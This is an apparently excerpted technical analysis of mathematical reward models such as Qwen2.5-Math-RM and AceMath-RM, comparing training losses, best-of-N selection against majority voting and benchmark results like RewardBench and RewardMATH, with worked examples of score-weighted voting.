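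$$r_{\text{class}} = r_{\text{BT}} + \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where p is the share of the problem's solutions that are correct.

| Solver's success rate (p) | Score with check | Score without check | Probability correct with check | Probability correct without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.81 | −2.60 | 31% | 7% |
| 90% | 3.58 | 1.79 | 97% | 86% |

The gap between the two scores is 1.79 in both rows, as it is under the Bradley-Terry loss, so a perfect classifier would choose the same solutions. But the classifier also has to learn how difficult each problem is. This may take up part of its limited capacity and data, and errors in estimating difficulty add to its loss.

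A classifier's score estimates the probability that a solution is correct, so it is meaningful on its own. A user can reject every solution with less than a 50% chance of being correct, or send a problem to a stronger solver when even the best of eight solutions has a low score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a Bradley-Terry score must be calibrated before it can be used in these ways. A single curve for converting scores into probabilities cannot fully solve this, because the zero point of the scores can differ from one problem to another.

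Pointwise training can also use problems whose sampled solutions are all correct or all incorrect, which a ranking loss has to discard. If the solver gets a problem right 99% of the time, a ranking loss discards about 94% of the lists of six solutions sampled for it. The discarded lists contain no direct evidence about which solution to a problem is better, but they help a classifier learn how difficult problems are.

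Liu and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions in their candidate lists, which weakens both sides of this argument. If every list had exactly three of each, p would be one half for every problem in the training data, and a classifier would have no differences in difficulty to learn. It would then give a solution with a check an 80% chance of being correct on every problem, but the true figure is 31% on a problem that the solver gets right only 10% of the time. Balancing therefore gives a classifier less irrelevant information to learn, but its probabilities need correcting before anyone can apply thresholds to them.

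Training on comparisons may help more when a wrong solution closely resembles a correct one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes this argument for models that score individual steps. A wrong step can contain mostly valid reasoning and end in a small arithmetic error. A pointwise loss lowers the score for everything in that step, including the features it shares with a correct step, while a pairwise loss concentrates on the features that differ. In the paper's experiment, a pointwise-trained model accepted 67.3% of about 13,100 wrong steps, and a pairwise-trained model accepted 61.8%.

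That is an improvement, but both models accepted most of the wrong steps. The share accepted also depends on the threshold, and a model can lower that share by giving every step a low score, including correct ones. The argument does match the gradient of the listwise loss, in which features common to all the solutions cancel. Training gets this benefit only if the list contains convincing wrong solutions, and score-sorted sampling tends to leave those out.

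### Replacing comparisons with classification

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that the Bradley-Terry model is not necessary for choosing good responses. A reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. Any strictly increasing function of the true reward selects the same best response, so the reward model does not need to produce accurate Bradley-Terry probabilities.

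They then show that an ordinary classifier can also learn the order. The classifier learns to predict whether each response won or lost its comparison, without seeing the other response, and its output before the logistic function serves as the score. If it classifies both responses correctly, the winner gets a positive score and the loser a negative one, so the order is right. The share of misordered pairs is therefore at most the sum of the error rates on winners and losers. For example, if the classifier misclassifies 3% of winners and 5% of losers, it misorders at most 8% of pairs.

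The limit can be far from the actual error. A model that scores a correct solution 6.0 and an incorrect one 5.1 ranks them correctly but misclassifies the incorrect one. If it did this on every problem, it would misclassify every incorrect solution and still succeed every time at best-of-N. The argument shows that a good classifier is also a good ranker, but the converse does not hold, and training such a model to classify better would not improve its selections.

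Sun and colleagues tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with five random seeds for each set-up. They used conversations about being helpful and harmless, with responses from six versions of Gemma and Llama models. They labelled the responses with an existing reward model instead of human annotators, which let them control how often the labels were wrong. The reward models under test were small and scored each response from a vector representing it. Each then chose the best of 500 responses, and the researchers measured quality with the reward model that had supplied the labels.

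Models trained by classification generally chose better responses than models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and this held as the number of annotations varied from 5,000 to 40,000. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classification models lost less quality as that share rose.

These results are hard to apply to mathematics, partly because the labels differ. In the experiment, each label recorded the result of one comparison, so a good response could be labelled a loser because its opponent was even better. A maths solution is correct or incorrect regardless of what else is in the list. This should make classification easier, since the labels already have the form a classifier needs.

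Final-answer labels are also likely to be more accurate, which favours Bradley-Terry if the 10% boundary holds for maths. They may not be more accurate for every problem. In the earlier example of an easy problem and a checker that rejects 5% of right answers, 31% of the solutions labelled incorrect were correct. But pairing one of those with another correct solution creates a false difference between two correct answers, whereas a wrong preference label reverses a real difference, so the two errors may not be equally harmful. Score-sorted sampling also removes some of the mislabelled solutions, so AceMath-RM probably trained on fairly clean labels. Its small lead over the classifier is consistent with what Sun and colleagues found for clean labels.

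They also trained on comparisons between responses to different prompts, which gave better reward models than comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when the responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and smaller when they paired the best and worst of ten responses. Candidate lists resemble the best-and-worst pairs, since each list contains both correct and incorrect solutions. Comparing a correct solution to one problem with an incorrect solution to another would give the scores a more consistent zero point, and would need no extra passes if both problems were in the same batch. It would also make the model learn how difficult each problem is, as a classifier does.

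### When training on differences helps

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, examined mathematically when it helps to learn from differences between responses to the same prompt. They assumed that each response has a numerical reward and compared two methods that use squared errors. One fits the rewards directly, and the other fits the difference in reward between two responses.

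For squared errors, the effect of pairing is easy to state exactly. Let e_j be the model's error on response j, let n be the number of responses to the prompt and let ē be their average error. Then

$$\sum_{j<k} (e_j - e_k)^2 = n \sum_{j=1}^{n} (e_j - \bar{e})^2.$$

Fitting every pairwise difference in reward is the same as fitting the individual rewards while ignoring the average error on each prompt. This equivalence also lets the software compute the loss without looping over the pairs.

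Lee and colleagues mainly assume that the true reward is the sum of two parts. One part depends on both the prompt and the response, and the model can represent it. The other depends only on the prompt and may take any form, even one the model cannot represent. The second part cancels from every difference, so it cannot affect the difference method.

They first analysed a finite set of M possible scoring functions, with n responses to each of P prompts. They measured the error in the differences between responses, since only those affect selection. Leaving out numerical constants, their upper bounds on the mean squared error are

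$$\text{direct: } \varepsilon + \left(\frac{F^2 + FR}{P} + \frac{v}{nP}\right)\log\frac{M}{\delta}, \qquad \text{differences: } \left(\frac{F^2}{P} + \frac{v + FR}{nP}\right)\log\frac{M}{\delta}.$$

Here F is the largest score the functions can give, R is the largest possible reward, v is the noise in the rewards, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The term ε is the smallest error any of the functions can achieve on the full reward, including the part that depends only on the prompt.

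More data does not reduce ε, so direct regression may never overcome the error caused by a prompt effect it cannot represent. Lee and colleagues constructed a case in which direct regression keeps making bad choices however many prompts it is trained on, while the chance that the difference method chooses perfectly approaches one as the number of prompts grows. The difference method also makes better use of several responses per prompt, because the term containing R is divided by nP instead of P. With six responses per prompt, that term is a sixth as large.

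They found that no method is best in general when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as with a one-layer head on a frozen backbone. Taking differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt removes the prompt's bias, but it also discards information about the absolute level of the reward. Suppose that nearly all the responses to a prompt have the same value of the most important feature, but that this value varies between prompts. Comparisons within a prompt then provide little information about the feature's effect, which is clear from the absolute rewards.

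A simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt showed this trade-off. In one setting, only 2% of the responses differed from their prompt's usual choice in the feature that determined their value. Without a prompt effect, direct regression had 0.004 lower regret, which is the reward lost by not choosing the best available response. With the strongest prompt effect, the difference method had 0.249 lower regret.

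Candidate lists for mathematics always contain both correct and incorrect solutions, so comparisons between the two are not rare. This favours pairwise and listwise losses, which depend on differences between scores. But if developers balance the lists, these losses have less variation between problems to remove, which limits their advantage over pointwise training.

The two-part assumption also fits some losses better than others. A problem's difficulty adds the same amount, log(p/(1 − p)), to the classification score of every solution, but it doesn't add the same amount to every solution's probability of being correct, which squared-error regression on 0 and 1 estimates. In the example above, including a check raises that probability by 24 percentage points on the hard problem and by 12 on the easy one, so subtracting two probabilities doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. The proofs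 cover neither cross-entropy nor the Bradley-Terry loss, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for Bradley-Terry.

They also tested the two squared-error methods on responses from a 3B Llama model to 1,000 prompts from seven collections, including GSM8K and MATH. Three existing reward models supplied the rewards. They trained linear scorers on frozen vectors and varied the number of labelled responses per prompt from 2 to 512. With 64 or more responses, the method that used differences had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. At 512, it reduced regret by between 9.7% and 24.0%. Qwen2.5-Math-RM and AceMath-RM were trained on six solutions per problem, far fewer than the 64 at which the advantage became clear.

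In a smaller experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a scorer with a Bradley-Terry-type logistic pair loss and used its scores to decide which of several possible next steps a solution search should continue. With a linear head, the pairwise scorer led to 16 correct answers on 100 competition problems, and direct regression led to 15. With a two-layer head, the results were 13 and 10. Each result came from one search run, and gaps of one and three problems are too small to distinguish the methods.

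A developer can also combine the two losses. In their simulation, Lee and colleagues also trained on a weighted mixture of them, choosing the weight by testing on held-out prompts. As long as the data contained some informative comparisons, the mixture did about as well as the better of the two methods, and nobody had to know in advance which one was better. The same approach would add little computation for a maths reward model, because the software can compute both a listwise Bradley-Terry loss and a cross-entropy loss from the same six scores. The cross-entropy loss would also give the scores a zero point, although a developer using balanced lists would still have to correct the resulting probabilities for the solver's actual success rate.

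## How well the scores select correct solutions

On the 2024 test sets, choosing among eight solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-RM or AceMath-RM usually gives more correct answers than majority voting. Average accuracy rises by about half a point to six points, depending mainly on the solver. Even the best of these reward models closes little more than a third of the gap between voting and a perfect selector.

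### Qwen's best-of-8 tests

Yang and colleagues used seven English test sets: GSM8K, MATH, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, GaoKao 2023 En (problems from China's college entrance exam), College Math, and MMLU STEM (the science and mathematics part of MMLU). They compared best-of-8 selection with majority voting over eight solutions and with greedy decoding, which generates one solution by choosing the most likely token at each step. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the three Qwen2.5-Math solvers.

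| Solver | Greedy decoding | Voting | Selection | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.9 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 3.9 |
| 7B | 62.9 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| 72B | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 0.6 |

(The 62.9 seems to be a slip, since the seven scores behind it average 63.3.)

When the reward model chose among eight solutions from the 7B solver, accuracy was slightly higher than with a single solution from the 72B solver. But the reward model also has 72 billion parameters, so scoring eight solutions takes about eight times as much arithmetic as writing one solution of the same length with the 72B solver.

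Yang and colleagues conclude that selection is "substantially better" than voting for almost all benchmarks and models. Selection did win in almost all cases, in 19 of the 21 combinations of solver and test set, and in 20 of 21 when the solvers could run Python code. But its advantage wasn't substantial with the 72B solver, where two of its five wins were by 0.4 points. With the older Qwen2-Math-72B solver, selection trailed voting on four of the seven sets, each time by less than a point.

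Results on three Chinese test sets were similar, with average gains over voting of 2.2, 2.9 and 0.9 points for the three solvers. Selection did worse than voting, at 64.1% against 68.3%, when the 1.5B solver used Python on problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. Yang and colleagues report these figures but write that selection consistently beat voting on the Chinese sets too.

### Why the gain over voting shrinks

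The table gives the gain over voting in percentage points. The gain falls from 3.9 to 0.6 as the solver grows, but not on every test set.

| Test set | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| MATH | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| College Math | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| GaoKao 2023 En | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Minerva Math | 5.5 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 3.4 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| MMLU STEM | 4.5 | 4.9 | −4.8 |

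Selection can improve on voting only where the vote is wrong and at least one of the eight solutions is right. A strong solver leaves few such problems on an easy test set. On GSM8K, for example, voting with the 72B solver is right 96.0% of the time. On OlympiadBench it is right only half the time, and selection improves on voting more with the 72B solver than with the 1.5B solver.

The reward model's strength relative to the solver probably matters too. Qwen2.5-Math-RM has 48 times as many parameters as the smallest solver, so it can detect many mistakes that come from the small solver's limitations. The 72B solver is the same size as the reward model and had similar training, so the two are more likely to make the same errors.

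The published figures can't fully separate these explanations. Without MMLU STEM, selection gains 3.8, 2.3 and 1.5 points over voting, which is 10%, 7% and 5% of the errors that voting leaves. The falling share suggests a shortage of errors doesn't fully explain the decline. However, the larger solver's remaining errors may more often be on problems where all eight solutions are wrong, which no selector can fix. Pass@8 for each solver would settle this, but Yang and colleagues do not report it.

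Liu and colleagues found a similar decline with AceMath-72B-RM and their own AceMath-Instruct solvers. Selection improved on greedy decoding by 9.4 points at 1.5B (60.0% to 69.4%), 5.8 at 7B (67.2% to 73.0%) and 3.0 at 72B (71.8% to 74.8%). They give no voting results for these solvers, so voting might have achieved part of each gain without a reward model.

### The failure on MMLU STEM

With the 72B solver on MMLU STEM, selecting one of eight sampled solutions by score got 80.1%, compared with 84.9% for voting and 80.8% for a single solution from greedy decoding. This result alone lowers the average gain at 72B from 1.5 points to 0.6.

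The prompt may be part of the cause. Yang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt for written solutions to MMLU STEM, but not for the other six sets. Such examples shorten the solutions, so a reward model has less working to assess. The prompt contained no examples when the solvers could run Python. The table compares written solutions with Python-assisted ones on MMLU STEM, in per cent.

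| Solver | Written: voting | Written: selection | Python: voting | Python: selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 60.7 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 76.6 |
| 7B | 73.8 | 78.7 | 71.3 | 82.2 |
| 72B | 84.9 | 80.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 |

Voting is about equally accurate in both modes, but the reward model selects correct solutions much better in the Python mode. Its weaker selection in the other mode therefore seems to be due to the written solutions rather than the questions. However, the modes differ both in the use of worked examples and in whether solutions contain code and its output. Testing written solutions without the worked examples would show which difference matters.

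Large gains on multiple-choice questions may come partly from the reward model's own knowledge of science rather than from checking the solver's reasoning. AceMath-72B-RM raised the 1.5B AceMath solver's accuracy on MMLU STEM from 62.0% to 81.6%, by far its largest gain on any set. With only four options, eight solutions from a weak solver will often include the right letter, even if only by luck. A 72B reward model that can work out the answer itself then only has to favour a solution that ends with that letter.

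### AIME 2024

Yang and colleagues also tested their models on AIME 2024, using 64 or 256 solutions per problem instead of eight. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 30.

| Solver | Greedy decoding | Voting, 64 solutions | Selection, 64 solutions | Selection, 256 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72B, written | 9 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| 1.5B, Python | 7 | 9 | 18 | 19 |
| 7B, Python | 6 | 13 | 21 | 21 |
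| 72B, Python | 12 | 14 | 18 | 19 |

These gains look much larger than those at N = 8. Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one, and on problems this hard it often isn't. But there are only 30 problems. A method that solves such problems half the time will typically get 12 to 18 right, so the 7B solver's three-problem lead over the 72B solver is little evidence that it is better.

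The comparison between selection and voting is firmer because both use the same problems and the same solver. With the 7B solver and Python, selection solved eight more problems than voting. If selection gained eight problems and lost none, the probability of a result at least this favourable between two equally good methods would be 1 in 256. If it gained ten and lost two, the probability would still be only about 2%. For the 72B solver's written solutions, the probability of a gain of four with no losses would be 1 in 16.

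On AMC 2023, an easier contest with 40 test problems, selection had a smaller advantage over voting. With 64 Python solutions per problem, selection solved 36 problems with the smallest solver, 33 with the middle one and 37 with the largest, while voting solved 31, 31 and 36. With written solutions from the 72B solver, selection solved 29 and voting 30.

### AceMath-RewardBench

Yang and colleagues tested their reward model only on solutions from their own solvers. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, AceMath-RewardBench, to compare reward models on a wider range of writing. It uses the same seven test sets, except that MATH500 replaces the full MATH set.

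Eight solvers each wrote eight solutions to every problem, for a total of 64 candidates per problem. The solvers were the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B. For each test, the software draws eight of the 64 candidates at random and checks whether the one with the highest score is correct. It repeats this with 100 random seeds and averages the results.

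The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between voting and pass@8 each reward model closes.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 reward model, 20B | 61.32 | below voting |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.32 | below voting |
| InternLM2 reward model, 7B | 62.54 | below voting |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | 62.84 | below voting |
| Majority voting | 64.95 | 0% |
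| Skywork-o1 process reward model, 7B | 66.24 | 11% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 67.41 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 68.46 | 29% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 69.53 | 37% |
| Pass@8 (perfect selector) | 77.21 | 100% |

AceMath-72B-RM closes (69.53 − 64.95) / (77.21 − 64.95) = 4.58 / 12.26, or about 37%, of the gap to pass@8. Pass@8 is a somewhat generous ceiling because it counts any solution with the right final answer, including lucky guesses. Eight random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time. Even a model that judged reasoning correctly could therefore close only part of the gap, especially on MMLU STEM, where pass@8 is 96%.

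AceMath-72B-RM closes nearly half the gap on MMLU STEM and GaoKao 2023 En, but only 26% on Minerva Math and 16% on College Math. None of the reward models did well on College Math, where the best result was 47.29%, by Qwen's model, compared with 45.01% for voting and a ceiling of 56.38%. Errors in the reference answers or the answer checker would produce this pattern, because some correct solutions chosen by a reward model would be marked wrong, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

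The four models at the top of the table are general reward models, built to judge many kinds of response. They ranked among the best on an earlier benchmark, and Liu and colleagues note that half of Skywork-Reward's training data was mathematical. Still, choosing the most common answer works better than choosing the solution they score highest. Their selections are probably better than random ones, which should be correct roughly 56% of the time. That estimate is based on the average greedy accuracy of the eight solvers, or of close relatives where exact figures are missing.

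### What a mixed pool measures

Mixing solvers makes the benchmark a broad test of reward models, but people don't normally use best-of-N this way. A user with access to all eight solvers would not sample from them at random. Qwen2.5-Math-72B alone averages 68.2% with greedy decoding on almost the same test sets, only 1.3 points less than AceMath-72B-RM achieves by choosing among eight solutions from the mixed pool.

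The mixed pool also rewards a model for recognising which solver wrote a solution, as the mixed training lists do. This shortcut is useless when one solver writes all the candidates.

AceMath-RM may also have benefited from training on solutions from some of the benchmark's solvers. At least four of the eight (both Llama models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B) also generated solutions for its training lists. Qwen2.5-Math-RM was trained only on Qwen solutions, so half of the pool was less similar in style to its training data. Liu and colleagues also compared the two 72B reward models on solutions from AceMath-7B-Instruct alone, and AceMath-RM again did better, with 72.6% at N = 8. But that solver had also contributed to AceMath-RM's training data.

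AceMath-72B-RM leads Qwen's model by 1.07 points on average and is ahead on six of the seven sets. MMLU STEM contributes more than a third of that lead, and without it the average lead is 0.8 points. The lead on MATH500 is 0.09 points, or less than half a problem, and the lead on Minerva Math is 1.46 points, or four problems out of 272. The 100 random draws do not remove the uncertainty from the limited number of problems.

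### One correct solution against nine wrong ones

Some benchmarks test reward models on fixed sets of solutions instead of fresh samples. *RewardBench* (2024) includes pairs of solutions to competition problems from MATH. Each pair contains the correct reference solution, written by a person, and an incorrect solution from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. A reward model succeeds if it gives the correct solution the higher score, so random scoring would succeed half the time.

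Several reward models get about 95% or more of these pairs right, but the correct solution is usually recognisable by its form, because people write shorter solutions with fewer steps than language models do. A reward model could do well by always giving the higher score to the solution with fewer steps, without assessing the mathematics in either one.

Kim, Kang and colleagues proposed a harder test, RewardMATH, in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024). It has one correct solution and nine incorrect ones for each of 483 problems from MATH500. GPT-4 rewrote human solutions to produce the correct ones, which makes them look more like a language model's work. The incorrect solutions come from 14 models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), which reuses the benchmark. The reward model must score the correct solution above all nine others, so random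 scores succeed 10% of the time.

Ranking a correct solution above nine wrong ones is harder than ranking it above one, even without any difference in style. If a reward model scores the correct solution above a typical wrong one 95% of the time, and the nine comparisons are independent, it scores the correct solution above all nine with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%. In practice the comparisons share the same correct solution and tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure should be higher. The table applies this calculation to each model's RewardBench accuracy to give the lowest RewardMATH accuracy one would expect if the pairs in the two benchmarks were equally hard. The second and fourth columns show the accuracies reported by Liu and colleagues, in per cent.

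| Reward model | RewardBench | Expected minimum on RewardMATH | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 98.70 | 89 | 20.50 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 96.87 | 75 | 22.15 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 95.10 | 64 | 33.95 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 94.90 | 62 | 37.27 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 92.62 | 50 | 57.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 95.97 | 69 | 68.53 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.09 | 77 | 68.94 |

The general reward models score far below the expected minimum, so the number of opponents cannot explain their drop. Most of their success on RewardBench must have depended on something that the RewardMATH comparisons lack, most likely style. For the three maths models, the extra opponents account for most or all of the drop, and AceMath-7B-RM scores above its expected minimum.

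Results from *RM-Bench* (2024) support the style explanation. Like RewardBench, it compares each correct maths solution with one incorrect solution, but GPT-4o wrote both, so there is no human style to recognise. Skywork-Reward's accuracy on these pairs was 60.6%, and the InternLM2 models reached 66.8% (20B) and 71.4% (7B), all much closer to the 50% expected from guessing than their RewardBench scores. Some of the drop could also come from errors that are harder to spot.

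Skywork-o1's 7B process reward model showed the reverse pattern. It got only 78.52% of the RewardBench pairs right, but its score of 51.34% on RewardMATH was well above those of the general models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the human solutions leave out steps that this model needs. Language models prompted to act as judges did poorly on both tests. GPT-4o got 72.50% on RewardBench and 25.98% on RewardMATH, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 70.70% and 15.32%.

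RewardMATH does not fully remove the effect of writing style. GPT-4 rewrote every correct solution, while the wrong ones come from many models, so a bias for or against GPT-4's style could still affect the results. The benchmark also does not establish which 72B reward model is better, because AceMath's lead of 0.41 points is two problems out of 483.

Testing a correct solution against nine wrong ones is also more informative about best-of-N than testing it against one, because in best-of-N a correct solution has to outscore every wrong one. According to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, the design is meant to avoid generalising from too few cases. Kim and colleagues report that RewardMATH results correlate strongly with how good a solver becomes when optimised against the reward model's scores, whereas results on the earlier benchmark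 hardly correlate with this.

### Model size and training data

Liu and colleagues trained reward models of six sizes, from 0.5B to 32B parameters, to see whether a larger backbone or more data helps more. They started from the general Qwen2.5-Instruct models, which come in more sizes than the maths versions, and made one pass over the data. During training they measured best-of-8 accuracy on each of the seven test sets.

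On GSM8K, reward models of every size kept improving as training went on, and larger ones reached higher accuracy. On Minerva Math, MMLU STEM and OlympiadBench, the 0.5B and 1.5B models hardly improved with more data, while the 14B and 32B models gained more. Liu and colleagues conclude that increasing model size helps more than adding data.

They attribute the difference to the college-level knowledge that the harder sets require. A model can learn little physics or chemistry from labels of "correct" or "incorrect", so the backbone must already have most of that knowledge from pretraining, and small backbones have less of it. The results for AceMath-RM fit this explanation. Going from 7B to 72B added 6.2 points on MMLU STEM and 3.1 on Minerva Math, but only 0.6 on GSM8K and 0.4 on College Math. The explanation fits OlympiadBench less well, since olympiad problems usually require ingenuity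 more than advanced knowledge. A small reward model may fail there because it cannot follow a difficult argument.

A learning curve from a single run is an imperfect guide to the value of more data. AceMath-RM's training gradually lowered the learning rate, and models often improve as the rate falls. If the smaller experiments did the same, a model halfway through its run would be worse than one that had finished a run on half the data. The curves would then exaggerate the benefit of more data, which would strengthen the conclusion that model size matters more than data.

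These experiments also add only problems from the same collection, with solutions from the same 14 solvers, so they don't show how harder problems or more convincing wrong solutions would affect a small backbone.

### Tests by the developers and by others

Nearly all these results come from the developers of the reward models. Yang and colleagues chose the test sets, wrote the answer checker and supplied the solvers. Liu and colleagues designed AceMath-RewardBench, used it to compare backbones, losses and sampling methods, and then reported their final model's lead on it. Choosing the best of several designs on a test set slightly inflates the chosen design's score. The designs differed by less than a point, so this inflation probably explains only part of the 1.07-point lead over Qwen's model and very little of the 4.58-point lead over voting.

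Both teams tried to keep test problems out of the training data. Yang and colleagues removed any training problem that shared 13 consecutive words or symbols with a test problem and was similar enough to it in the rest of its text. For example, they dropped a problem asking for the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8 because a test problem asks for the remainder when the same sum is divided by 9. This kind of filter catches close copies, but not problems that require the same idea and are worded differently.

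The best outside evidence for Qwen2.5-Math-RM comes from NVIDIA, which has a competing model. On AceMath-RewardBench, Qwen's model beat voting by 3.51 points, even though half of the solvers came from other developers. It also beat voting by six points on MMLU STEM, where it had failed with the 72B solver, so it does not fail on every set of solutions there. AceMath-RM has no comparable outside evidence on these benchmarks.

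Other researchers have since reused the benchmarks, mostly to test different kinds of judge:

- The Qwen team repeated its best-of-8 procedure in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), with the same seven test sets and solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The purpose was to evaluate process reward models, which scored each solution by the product of its step scores.
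- *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) turned RewardMATH back into pairs by drawing one of the nine wrong solutions at random. Language-model judges with access to external tools consistently beat judges without them, and by a wider margin than on RewardBench's maths pairs.
- Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, used AceMath-RewardBench to compare process reward models on up to 64 solutions per problem. Their own 4B model reached 97.0% on GSM8K and 90.0% on MATH500 with 64 solutions.

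The figures from Bao and colleagues cannot be compared with those for AceMath-RM. They include neither AceMath-RM nor Qwen2.5-Math-RM, and the ceiling, the highest accuracy that selection could reach, is higher with 64 solutions than with eight. Their model's 72.0% on College Math is also so far above the 56.4% ceiling for eight solutions that the set-ups probably differ in another way, such as the choice of problems or the answer checker.

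Results from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to RewardBench, suggest that general reward models remained weak in mathematics. The benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four responses, and maths was among the hardest parts for the top models.

All the results above for Qwen2.5-Math-RM and AceMath-RM used solutions from 2024 models, which were usually a page or two at most, so they may not hold for later solvers, which write far longer solutions. In the test by Yu and colleagues on such longer solutions, AceMath-7B-RM reached 48.1%, below the 54.2% for voting.

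## Combining scores with voting, and comparison with other verifiers

On long reasoning, choosing the solution a reward model scores highest can do worse than majority voting. The scores can still improve the vote if they are used to weight each solution. This matters most when N, the number of sampled solutions, is large, because best-of-N is then most likely to choose an overrated solution.

### Why the highest score can mislead at large N

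Suppose a solver writes a correct solution to a problem 30% of the time, an ordinary wrong one 69% of the time and a convincing wrong one 1% of the time. The reward model scores convincing wrong solutions above correct ones, and correct ones above ordinary wrong ones. Best-of-N succeeds if the N solutions include at least one correct one and no convincing wrong one, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.69ᴺ.

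| N | Pass@N | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 73.4% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| 32 | 100.0% | 72.5% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 27.6% |

This reward model ranks 98.6% of correct-incorrect pairs correctly, but accuracy peaks at 88.0% with ten sampled solutions. Beyond ten, the samples almost always include a correct solution, and each additional one mainly increases the chance of including a convincing incorrect solution.

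Average accuracy on a benchmark can keep rising as more solutions are sampled, even while accuracy on some problems falls. Liu and colleagues' curve for AceMath-72B-RM is still rising at N = 128. On solutions from the 7B AceMath-Instruct, average accuracy goes from 72.6% at N = 8 to 74.4% at N = 128, a gain of less than half a point per doubling. With a weaker reward model, accuracy can fall over the same range. In *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the accuracy of GRM-Gemma-2B, a 2B general reward model, fell on GSM8K from 77.9% at N = 32 to 73.4% at N = 128.

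Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive a bound that contains both effects. They judge a selection method by its win rate, which is the probability that the selected solution is better than a fresh sample from the solver, with ties counting as half. When solutions are simply correct or incorrect, a gap in win rate is half the gap in accuracy. The reward model's error, ε, is the average penalty over random pairs of the solver's solutions. A pair ranked the wrong way round costs 1, and a pair that is tied in quality but not in score, or the reverse, costs ½. Up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of an ideal solver's by at most

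$$N\varepsilon\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \mathcal{E}_M, \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The first term, the harm from overrated solutions, grows with N. Best-of-N can multiply the probability of any solution by at most N, since the solver has to write a solution before the reward model can pick it. If the solver makes a particular mistake 1% of the time, best-of-8 can therefore select it at most 8% of the time.

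The second term, 𝓔_M, measures how much of the ideal solver's output the real one is unlikely to produce in about M attempts. If the ideal solver writes only correct solutions and the real one writes a correct solution with probability p, the term equals 1 − pM and drops to zero once M reaches 1/p. In the example, p is 0.3 and ε is 0.013. Without the constant factor, the bound is smallest at about N = 15, close to the true optimum of 10.

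Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no other rule that uses only the samples and their scores can do much better than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. But the theorem is hard to apply literally to a model like AceMath-RM. Two correct solutions are tied in quality, but a scalar head almost never gives them the same score, so every such pair counts as an error of ½. With two classes of solution, this alone makes ε at least 0.25, which leaves the bound too loose to be informative. The theorem is more useful for explaining the shape of the curve than for predicting where a particular model will peak.

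Their remedy is to pick at random from the highest-scoring 1/M of the solutions instead of taking the top one. In the example, with N = 128 and M = 10, the pick is from the top 13. On average 1.3 of these are convincing wrong solutions and the rest are correct, so accuracy is about 90%, compared with 27.6% for the top solution. Raising N further no longer lowers accuracy. But M needs tuning because the right value depends on the problem. If the solver were right only 5% of the time, the top tenth would also contain many ordinary wrong solutions, and accuracy would be about 50%. Sriraman and Block expect most users to stay with plain best-of-N.

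### Score-weighted voting

A vote offers different protection against a single overrated solution. In score-weighted voting, each solution votes for its final answer with a weight that depends on its score, and the answer with the largest total wins:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} f(r_i),$$

where aᵢ is the final answer of solution i, rᵢ is its score and f is an increasing function with positive values. Take the earlier problem whose correct answer is 67, with eight new invented scores and the logistic function σ as f.

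| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 (wrong) | 0, −0.5, −1.0, −2.0 | 4 | 1.27 |
| 67 (correct) | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 3 | 2.43 |
| 66 (wrong) | 2.5 | 1 | 0.92 |

Majority voting returns 83 and best-of-N returns 66. Only the weighted vote returns 67, because that answer has both several votes and good scores.

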